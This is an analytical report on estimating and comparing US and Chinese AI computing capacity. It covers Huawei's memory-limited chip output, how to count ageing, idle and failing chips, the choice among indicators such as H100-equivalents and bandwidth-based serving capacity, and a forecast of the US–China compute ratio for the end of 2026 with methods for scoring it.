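Usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what remains after losses in making the memory and attaching it to chips. The gap in total compute is roughly the gap in memory multiplied by the gap in compute per gigabyte. By 2028 China's memory shortage would be much less severe, but Nvidia would pair each gigabyte with far more compute. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) that year, which is 1% of Nvidia's output, or about 3% measured by bandwidth.

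The 73-fold gap depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's wafer figure only in December, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. These assumptions cut Huawei's estimated 2026 output from Chinese memory to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so without them the gap would be closer to 18-fold.

The figures for 2028 depend on the design of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports said it would have one terabyte. With that much memory and the same speed, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would shrink to about 2.3 times, and its lead in total compute to about 25 times.

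Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's compute output, but not enough to match Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, it would spend over $40 billion and still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's compute.

### Huawei's roadmap and the optimistic case

Huawei presents its weaker chips as a constraint it can overcome through engineering. Verdict quotes its chairman, Eric Xu, as aiming to meet China's demand with large linked systems built on the processes "practically available" in mainland China. Huawei plans to double performance per chip with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Either option uses more silicon and makes manufacturing failures more costly.

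*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had split the Ascend 960 into two chips and moved the training version three quarters ahead of its earlier schedule. Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Finishing a design earlier doesn't add much compute if there isn't enough memory to build the chips.

Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on another in 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks of them would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid much of that loss, and export controls do not cover the machines that bond tested dies. Even so, Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips on a much denser process in 2028.

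The most optimistic figures for China concern wafers. A Nikkei report relayed by KrASIA describes a target of 100,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, within one or two years, and another 500,000 by 2030. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines whether such an expansion, with small dies and advanced packaging, could offset the export controls. At 10 H100e per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would provide 12 million H100e a year, about half of Nvidia's output in 2026. But the chips would need about 115 million HBM stacks, nearly 60 times what Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT this year. Some of the wafers would also go to phones and other products.

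Epoch AI's optimistic scenario instead estimates output from memory supply. It assumes that by the end of 2030 China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

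## How should old, idle and failing chips be counted?

Most estimates of national compute add up the chips a country has bought and assume they all still work. If purchases are growing quickly, discarded chips barely change the total, and delivered chips that are not yet running matter more. If purchases have slowed, old chips can make up a third of the total. Idle chips are a separate case because they can start work as soon as a customer wants them.

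### How national accounts count ageing machines

Statisticians have the same problem with trucks and machine tools. OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statistical agencies, describes their usual solution, the perpetual inventory method. The agency adds up past investment at the prices of one reference year and then makes deductions for age. It can arrive at three different totals:

- The gross stock leaves out only the machines that have gone out of service.
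- The productive stock also marks down each remaining machine for the work it can no longer do.
- The net stock, or wealth stock, marks down each machine to what it would sell for.

A machine's resale price can fall much faster than its performance. The OECD's example is a six-month-old car that may run as well as a new one but sells for 20% less. Chips are a more extreme case. A working chip performs about as many operations per second in its sixth year as in its first, but *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's A100, which launched at $12,000 in 2020, sold for $1,900 second-hand in March 2026. If a company bought 1,000 A100s at launch and all still work, their wealth stock has fallen from $12 million to $1.9 million, but their capacity is still 320 H100e.

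Forecasters of AI capacity need the productive stock, which for chips is the sum of the H100e added each year multiplied by the share still in service. This needs no further deduction for obsolescence, because an A100 already counts as only 0.32 of an H100. Marking it down again for its low resale price would count its obsolescence twice.

The public dispute about chip depreciation is therefore mostly irrelevant to measuring compute capacity, because understating depreciation in company accounts would not change how much work the chips can do. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), companies spread the cost of accelerators over five or six years. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry expects large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro calls such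 fears overstated.

### How much do retirements change the total?

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. It argues that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, and that sales have grown so fast that chips from the last two years would make up most of the total even if chips lasted forever.

A short calculation can test this. If yearly additions have long grown by a factor of g each year, so has the cumulative stock. The stock three years ago was therefore g⁻³ of today's, so that share of today's stock is more than three years old. The table shows how much of the cumulative total would be gone under three assumptions about chip lifetimes. The last column uses the formula m ÷ (ln g + m), where m = −ln(1 − 0.09).

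| Yearly growth in additions | Every chip retires at 3 years | Every chip retires at 6 years | 9% of chips die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 3% | 0.1% | 7% |
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 1.5-fold | 30% | 9% | 19% |

Epoch AI's argument holds for the world and for the United States, which has most of the world's compute. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, cutting the assumed lifetime of chips from six years to three lowers the estimated stock by only 6%. By contrast, the OECD reports that when Canada's statisticians halved the assumed lifetimes of manufacturing assets, their estimate of the stock fell by up to 50%.

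China is also in the fast-growing group for now, since its official capacity grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. Its 2030 target implies much slower growth, roughly 37% to 44% a year. At that rate, chips installed more than three years earlier would make up 34% to 39% of the 2030 total. A forecast of China's compute in 2030 therefore needs an assumption about chip retirement, while an estimate for 2026 hardly needs one.

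Nvidia could not legally sell China the A100, A800 or H800 after the October 2023 export-control rule, so nearly all of China's chips of those models are now at least three years old. They made up 19% of the 1.14 million H100e that China had from legal Nvidia imports and Huawei at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's 2026 output lowers that share to about 11%. In the extreme case, if a country builds one national cluster and then stops buying chips, its whole stock will pass any given age at the same time.

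Epoch AI's data also omit older chips, because the Nvidia series starts in 2022 and the others start later. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, the missing chips would be less than 4% of the Nvidia total at the end of 2025, about enough to cancel a small overcount from ignoring retirements.

### How long do chips last?

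The shortest estimate of chip life, one to three years, comes from an unnamed Google architect quoted by Tom's Hardware. The same article gives a failure rate calculated from Meta's training of Llama 3. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faulty memory 72 times, or about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. SpaceDaily later reported this as an annual failure rate of 9%.

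Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Meta counted interruptions, and that after most memory errors the same chip is back in use after a restart. He instead counts replacements on Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois, and gets 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. These rates are based on only four A100 replacements and two H100 replacements, so a true H100 rate from 0.1% to 3% would fit the data. The chips may also have been lightly used. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that Delta's H100s were busy only about 20% of the time in their first months.

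Two older supercomputers provide much larger samples. Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's V100s at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% had an uncorrectable memory error. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an earlier machine, over nearly seven years, in which 22% failed at least once, or 3% to 4% a year. Newer chips can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, so Titan's rate is probably too high for them. A permanent loss of 1% to 4% a year seems reasonable, and at 2.5-fold annual growth this would lower a national total by about the same percentages.

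Owners usually retire chips before they break. According to Zeoli, Google's cloud withdrew the P100 nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight. Goedecke cites a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired an A100 server. Cloud companies benefit when investors believe chips last a long time, so signed contracts are better evidence than such claims. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that one cloud company has contracts to rent out A100s into 2029.

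A withdrawn chip can remain in the national stock. The OECD counts an exported machine as retired, but not one that a company sells second-hand within the country for further use. Cao and colleagues bought 128 used V100s, which now cost about $60 each, and ran AI models on them for a year.

Their results also show that the H100e weight can overstate an old chip's output on large models. The V100's peak 16-bit speed, about 125 trillion operations per second, would give it a weight of 0.06. Multiplying Cao and colleagues' figures for output per dollar by the chip prices gives a V100 about 1/17 of an H100's output on a model with 8 billion parameters, which matches the weight. On a model with 70 billion parameters, its output is only about 1/200 of an H100's, because models have grown to need more memory than the V100's 16 gigabytes.

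Old chips stop being used in the largest training runs even sooner. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs, starting with the V100, and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. A measure of frontier training capacity should therefore assume a shorter chip life than a measure of capacity to serve users.

Power shortages can make owners retire old chips sooner or keep them longer. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that where electricity is scarce, an old chip can become uneconomical because a new one earns several times as much from the same power. But Tom's Hardware credits power constraints and older buildings with keeping CoreWeave's A100s profitable. Both can be right, because owners gain by replacing old chips if they can get new ones and install them in the same building, but do better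 to keep them if the building can't power or cool the new ones. China has plenty of electricity and too few chips, so its old chips should stay in service longer than America's.

### Chips under repair

Most faults take a machine out of service only temporarily. In a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs, hardware caused only 41% of the recorded faults, while software caused 46% and the building or its environment 13% (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*).

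Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU machines were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, repairs would take only 0.5% off a national total. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many repairs left to the vendor. If each repair took a month, 2% to 5% of the machines would be out of service at any time.

A single failure can halt a large training run, so such runs need spare machines, which Cui and colleagues estimate at 5% to 20% of the number in use. A forecaster should subtract these spares when estimating the largest possible training run, but not when calculating the national total, because they can run other jobs until they are needed.

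### Chips that have arrived but are not running

The growth formula also gives the effect of delivery delays. If chips start running L years after the seller counts them, the working stock is g⁻ᴸ times the counted stock.

| Yearly growth in additions | Not yet running, 3-month delay | Not yet running, 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 26% | 45% |
| 2.5-fold | 20% | 37% |
| 1.5-fold | 10% | 18% |

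At current growth rates, a delay of three months changes the total more than scrapping every chip when it turns three years old would. The delay changes the ratio between two countries much less, as long as their growth rates and delays are similar.

There is little evidence on how long the delay lasts. Epoch AI's dates leave out assembly and installation time, and new machines also go through testing. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) report in *HardwareDx* that Google used an automated diagnosis system to cut this testing time by 28% for GPUs and 25% for its own TPUs.

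The delay varied between buildings at Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI estimates that the first building started operating about three and a half months after its structure was complete. Another building was nearly complete on the same date but took almost 15 months, partly because it still lacked cooling towers. For the next building to open, Epoch AI assumes that installing the servers will take three months.

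Chips that lack electricity or sit in storage, such as the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, should not count as capacity, even if they have been sold. Electricity does not seem to limit China's capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put China's data centers at over 24 gigawatts and describe the country as largely free of power constraints. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the 1.9 million H100e on Chinese territory at the end of 2025 would need about 4 gigawatts, a sixth of that.

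### Idle data centers in China

Reports of empty Chinese data centers often mix up missing chips with unused ones. Guancha (2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, a Chinese news site's analysis, separates five things that people mean by utilization:

- the share of rack space that holds equipment
- the share of installed equipment that is switched on
- how heavily the chips are loaded while they run
- how much of a training run's time goes into useful work
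- how much of the capacity brings in paying customers

Only the first two, empty racks and switched-off equipment, affect capacity. The other three describe use. An empty rack contains no chip to count, and switched-off equipment counts only if the site has power for it. Guancha gives the example of a center in western China with less than half of its racks filled and less than 30% utilization of its installed servers. Its output is under 15% of what it could deliver with every rack filled and fully used, but most of its installed capacity is available.

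*全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centers in use in June 2026, and that a research institute of the server maker Inspur put their average utilization at about 30%. It also cites 2025 CAICT figures, in which customers used 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion available card-hours, or 37%.

The CAICT figure probably covers only a small part of China's chips. Its 3.8 billion card-hours equal about 434,000 chips running continuously for a year (8,760 hours), while ChinaTalk counted 3.2 million chips from Nvidia and Huawei alone. Chips bought during the year explain some of the gap, but the CAICT also seems to have left out most chips that large internet companies run for themselves. Wu Yongming, chief executive of Alibaba, one of those companies, says almost no card in its cloud servers is idle.

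Using 37% instead of 20% as the share of chips in use would lower ChinaTalk's demand estimate from 2.8 million to 1.5 million H100e. This change would be a mistake if the idle centers differ from the rest, as they appear to.

Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the idle lower-end chips to software compatibility problems, poor matching of supply with demand, and weak scheduling. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai network executive, saying that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time".

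Low utilization is also less unusual than it sounds. Meta's Llama 3 cluster ran at about 38% of its peak performance during training, according to Tom's Hardware, although it was running almost all the time. That 38% can't be compared with China's 30%, which seems to measure how much of the centers' capacity customers use.

An idle chip is more useful for some jobs than for others. Guancha warns that a cluster of 1,000 chips with slow links and crude scheduling may do less work than a well-tuned cluster of 200. A forecaster can count the larger cluster in full when estimating how many users China could serve with small models, but should give it little or no weight when estimating the largest model China could train.

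## Which measures should a forecaster use?

The largest model a country can train and the number of users it can serve depend on different features of its chips, so no single total measures both. A forecaster can answer most questions with five indicators. In the formulas, n is the number of chips of one type, s is the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed in trillions of operations per second, and B is its memory bandwidth in trillions of bytes per second.

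| Indicator | Question it answers | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | How much arithmetic could all the chips do on paper? | sum of n × s ÷ 1,979 | Chip counts by model |
| Training capacity | How large a training run is possible? | the H100e sum, using speeds in the training format, for the largest connected cluster only | Chip counts and links for each large cluster |
| Serving capacity | How much text could the chips generate? | sum of n × B ÷ 3.35 | Chip counts by model |
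| Combined ratio | How do two countries compare if nobody knows the use? | √(training ratio × serving ratio) | Both ratios |
| Yearly additions | Which way is the balance moving? | the H100e or serving sum, for chips added that year | Sales, imports and domestic production by year |

### H100e as the baseline

H100e belongs first in any comparison because readers can check it. They can reproduce a total from chip counts and datasheets alone, and if they dispute a weight, they can replace it and recalculate. The main weakness of H100e is that it ignores memory and interconnect.

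Another weakness is that Epoch AI's sales data leave out Intel's Gaudi, Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and the chips of Groq and Cerebras, all American designs. The data also leave out eight smaller Chinese makers, which probably matter more because their compute equals about 9% of the 1.8 million H100e that China had from Nvidia, Huawei and smugglers at the end of 2025.

### Training capacity

A training run needs chips on a fast shared network, so this measure counts only one cluster per country. It also rates chips by their speed in the number format developers train in. The Ascend 910C has no FP8 circuits, so it counts as 0.38 of an H100 under this measure and 0.77 in H100e.

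The best data come from lists of clusters. Epoch AI has compiled more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5 times a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. The measure's weakness is that a single undisclosed site can change a country's figure. It is also hard to determine which chips are connected. Huawei's Horinger site had about 81,000 H100e running in three buildings in August 2026, with about half of them in one building. The site's training capacity is therefore about 81,000 H100e if a fast network joins the buildings and about 40,000 if not, so a careful report gives both figures.

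Epoch AI found that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies an American lead of about 14 to 1 in single-site capacity. Horinger may not be China's largest cluster, so the true lead could be smaller.

### Serving capacity

This measure suits text generation for a few users at a time. It needs no test results, because datasheets list the bandwidth of nearly every chip, including Huawei's.

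A measure that counts only HBM bandwidth fails for chips that keep the model in memory built into the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's LPU, which has no HBM but moves data at 150 trillion bytes a second, compared with 8 trillion for a B200. Under that measure, the LPU would count as zero. Counting its on-chip bandwidth would make one LPU equal to 45 H100s, which is far too many because its memory is too small to hold a large model. As long as such chips are rare, a forecaster can leave them out and say so.

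Bandwidth also doesn't measure the gains from linking chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Epoch AI's new index puts a GB300's capacity for running AI agents at about 25 times an H100's, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed and 2.4 times the bandwidth. The index also gives each GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip made from the same silicon in a group of eight. The serving ratio therefore probably understates the American lead in running agents.

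The index may be the better guide to that job, but tested or modeled weights depend on the conditions. In November 2026 the industry group MLCommons published results for Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same class of system produced about 800 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. The companies WEKA and Nebius also got 3.7 times as much output from one eight-chip machine by adding shared storage for text that the chips had already processed. Forecasters who use tested weights should follow those companies' rules, which are to give every system the same workload and response times, measure the whole system, run it for at least eight hours, and count only successful output.

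### The combined ratio and yearly additions

The combined ratio is a geometric mean, like the Fisher index. Cluster data are too thin for a reliable training ratio, so the H100e ratio has to stand in for now. If the American totals from the recount by speed and bandwidth kept growing at the same rate until December 2025, the United States had about 15.0 million H100e by then. China had 1.80 million, including smuggled chips, a ratio of 8.3. By bandwidth, the United States had the equivalent of 15.3 million H100s and China had 3.66 million, a ratio of 4.2.

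The geometric mean of the two ratios is 5.9. No country does exactly the mixture of work that this number represents, so forecasters should always report both ratios alongside it.

Additions show changes that are hard to see in a large stock, such as the effect of a new export rule, but they are sensitive to timing. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong enter China in January 2027 instead of December 2026, China's additions for 2026 fall by about two thirds of Huawei's expected output that year.

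### Choosing an indicator before seeing the result

When there are several indicators, an advocate of any policy can pick one that suits it. For example, combining two sets of weights with three ways of counting China's chips (with or without smuggled and rented ones) gives six estimates of the American lead for the end of 2025, from about 3 to 1 up to 13 to 1.

Publishing only one number would not solve this problem, because everyone would then be relying on the same choice of weights. A better safeguard is for the forecaster to state the question first, choose the measure that fits it, and publish the other measures alongside it, saying whether the conclusion still holds under them. The United States has more AI compute than China at both 3 to 1 and 13 to 1, but China has less than a tenth of America's compute only near the top of that range. Anyone who makes the second claim should therefore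 explain why the boundary and weights behind it fit the question.

This doesn't stop a determined advocate, but it lets readers see what the advocate left out.

### Reporting rules

A national compute figure needs at least four definitions: its boundary, date, number format and weights. A complete statement might read, "At the end of 2025, China had 1.8 million H100e on its territory (peak dense 8-bit speed, H100 = 1), from legal Nvidia sales, Huawei and smuggling, excluding smaller Chinese makers and compute rented abroad."

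Number formats can change a growth rate even when the chip counts are the same. Epoch AI's figures on spending and performance per dollar imply that the chips sold in 2025 had 3.1 times the computing power of those sold in 2024, while its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) gives 2.7 times. The first figure uses TPP and the second uses H100e, and the GB300 explains nearly all of the gap. The GB300 performs about three 4-bit operations for every 8-bit one, so TPP counts it as about 3.8 H100s, while H100e counts it as 2.5.

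The H100 will also become a poor reference as it goes out of use. Changing the reference does not affect countries' shares in H100e, but it does affect weights from tests, because a model that barely fits on an H100 makes every newer chip look far better. Price statisticians handle such changes by linking two series in a period that both cover. Suppose a country scores 100 in 2025 and 300 in 2026 on a serving measure based on the H100, and 50 in 2026 and 120 in 2027 on a new one based on the GB300. The link is 300 ÷ 50 = 6, so the 2027 figure on the old scale is 120 × 6 = 720. Errors can build up with each link, so changing the reference every few years is safer than changing it every year.

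Every total also needs a range, with a note on where the range comes from. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges span a factor of about two. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its Huawei ranges too literally, because they aren't based on a revenue model. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could put the national H100e ratio of 8.3 anywhere from 5.5 to 10.5, given Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips.

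Revisions should be public, including those that correct errors. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high and its chip counts too low. Fixing only the bug would have put H100 and H200 sales above Nvidia's own figure, so Epoch AI also raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed. A reader who saw only the totals would not know that two changes had largely canceled out.

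When a method changes, the publisher should publish figures from both the old and new methods for at least a year. China reported its official AI compute total in FP32 for 2024 and in FP16 for 2025. Publishing either year's total in both formats would have let readers calculate its growth.

### More chips or better chips?

Growth in compute is the product of two factors:

growth in compute = growth in number of chips × growth in average quality weight

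Estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) imply a 21% gain in the average Google TPU, since 2.0 ÷ 1.65 is 1.21. The next table repeats this calculation for Nvidia and Huawei, using Epoch AI's sales estimates from January 2026.

| Chips sold | Growth in number | Growth in average weight | Growth in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs, Q2 to Q3 2026 | 1.65 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
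| Nvidia, Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia without the H20, same period | 1.28 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Huawei, 2024 to 2025 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Nvidia sold slightly fewer AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but their total computing power nearly tripled. The average chip improved partly because Nvidia sold almost no H20s, a weaker chip made for China. Excluding the H20, the number of chips sold rose 28%. Splitting global growth into chip numbers and performance per chip therefore mixes changes in technology with changes in who can buy which chip, so it is safer to split each country's growth separately.

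The weights affect the split too. If two thirds of the H100s and H200s sold in each quarter were H200s, Nvidia's sales measured by memory bandwidth grew only about 1.7-fold, because Blackwells added much more arithmetic speed than bandwidth.

The two factors need separate forecasts because different things drive them. The number of chips depends on orders, packaging, memory supply and export licenses. Average quality depends on when new models come out and how quickly they replace old ones, so it rises in steps. By the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's average chip had a weight of 2.3, and a Blackwell has a weight of about 2.5. Finishing the switch to Blackwells could add only another 10%, and after that the average could not rise until Nvidia shipped a faster chip. Extending the 2.9-fold gain for another year would therefore have implicitly assumed a new generation.

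Estimates of chip quality can also be less certain than estimates of chip counts. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Google's product mix in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose about 5%, while their estimated total computing power rose 36%. Most of the increase came from a higher average computing power per TPU.

A forecaster with a budget forecast can use a different split:

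growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Spending in 2025 was 1.63 times that of 2024, so at the average rate of improvement, the compute purchased would have grown 2.4-fold. It grew 3.1-fold because buyers got 91% more performance per dollar that year.

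### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. But it fitted that trend to the compute sold each quarter, which has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, as You finds.

A forecast of the stock should therefore start from additions:

stock growth next year = 1 + g × a

Here g is the factor by which additions grow each year, and a is the share of the current stock that arrived in the past year. The world stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a was two thirds at the end of that year. If g is 2.5, the stock grows 2.67-fold in 2026 and 2.56-fold in 2027.

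Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, this gives 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later. Extending the older 3.3-fold trend gives 66 million and 218 million, so the forecast after two years is about 60% higher.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

The same method can forecast the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If two thirds of the 15.0 million American H100e arrived in 2025, that year's additions were 10 million, and at 2.5 times that number, the 2026 additions would be 25 million. Blackwells have about 0.945 H100s' worth of bandwidth per H100e, so the 2026 additions would equal 23.6 million H100s by bandwidth.

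For China, the forecast adds Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output and assumes that 600,000 H200s arrive, legally or not. All quantities in the table are in millions of H100s.

| | By peak 8-bit speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| United States, end of 2025 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| American additions, 2026 | 25.0 | 23.6 |
| China, end of 2025 | 1.80 | 3.66 |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 0.88 | 1.15 |
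| H200 imports, 2026 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Ratio, end of 2025 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Ratio of 2026 additions | 17 | 12 |
| Ratio, end of 2026 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Range for end of 2026 | 8 to 16 | 5 to 8 |

The American lead grows under both indicators, and the combined ratio rises from 5.9 to 9.1. As a check on the additions, the ratio without the H200s is 28 to 1, close to the 31 to 1 that the Institute for Progress calculated for a year with no exports or smuggling.

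The ranges cover three uncertain inputs: growth in American additions of 2 to 3 times, H200 imports of zero to 1.5 million, and Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled before 2026. The calculation moves each input separately to the end of its range and measures the change in the logarithm of the ratio. It then combines the three changes by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which treats the errors as independent. They may not be, since a tighter export rule could reduce legal imports and increase smuggling.

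The ranges leave out the smaller Chinese makers, which had about 200,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count. Including that compute, plus the same amount again for 2026, would lower the speed ratio from 12 to 11. The ranges also don't account for the possibility that the newer Nvidia chips sold in 2026 have less bandwidth per H100e than Blackwells do, which would make the serving ratio lower than 6.9.

### Checking the forecast afterwards

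A forecaster should decide now how to settle the forecast, and record the formula, the version of the data used, and the source and date to be used for the answer, such as Epoch AI's sales and import data as they stand at the end of June 2027. Later revisions could change the answer, so it is worth settling the forecast again a year later and publishing both results.

If the forecast misses, a forecaster can find out why by replacing one input at a time with its actual value. Suppose the American additions turn out to be 22 million H100e and China imports 1.5 million H200s. The speed ratio is then 8.9, compared with a forecast of 12. Correcting only the American figure would have lowered the forecast to 11.3, while correcting only the imports would have lowered it to 9.6, so most of the error came from the imports. The same method can separate errors in forecasting the number of chips from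 errors in forecasting their quality.

Ranges need a score that rewards narrowness but penalizes misses. For a 90% range, forecasters can use the interval score:

score = ln(top ÷ bottom) + 20 × ln(miss)

The miss is the factor by which the outcome falls outside the range, or 1 if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. If the ratio is 12, a range of 8 to 16 scores 0.69 and a wider range of 6 to 20 scores 1.20. If the ratio is 18, the first range scores 3.05 and the second still scores 1.20. The central forecast should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that the ratio stays at 8.3.

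One outcome can't show whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Out of 20 outcomes, about 18 should fall inside the 90% ranges. The stock consists mostly of the same chips from one quarter to the next, so forecasts of each quarter's additions are a better test than forecasts of the stock.
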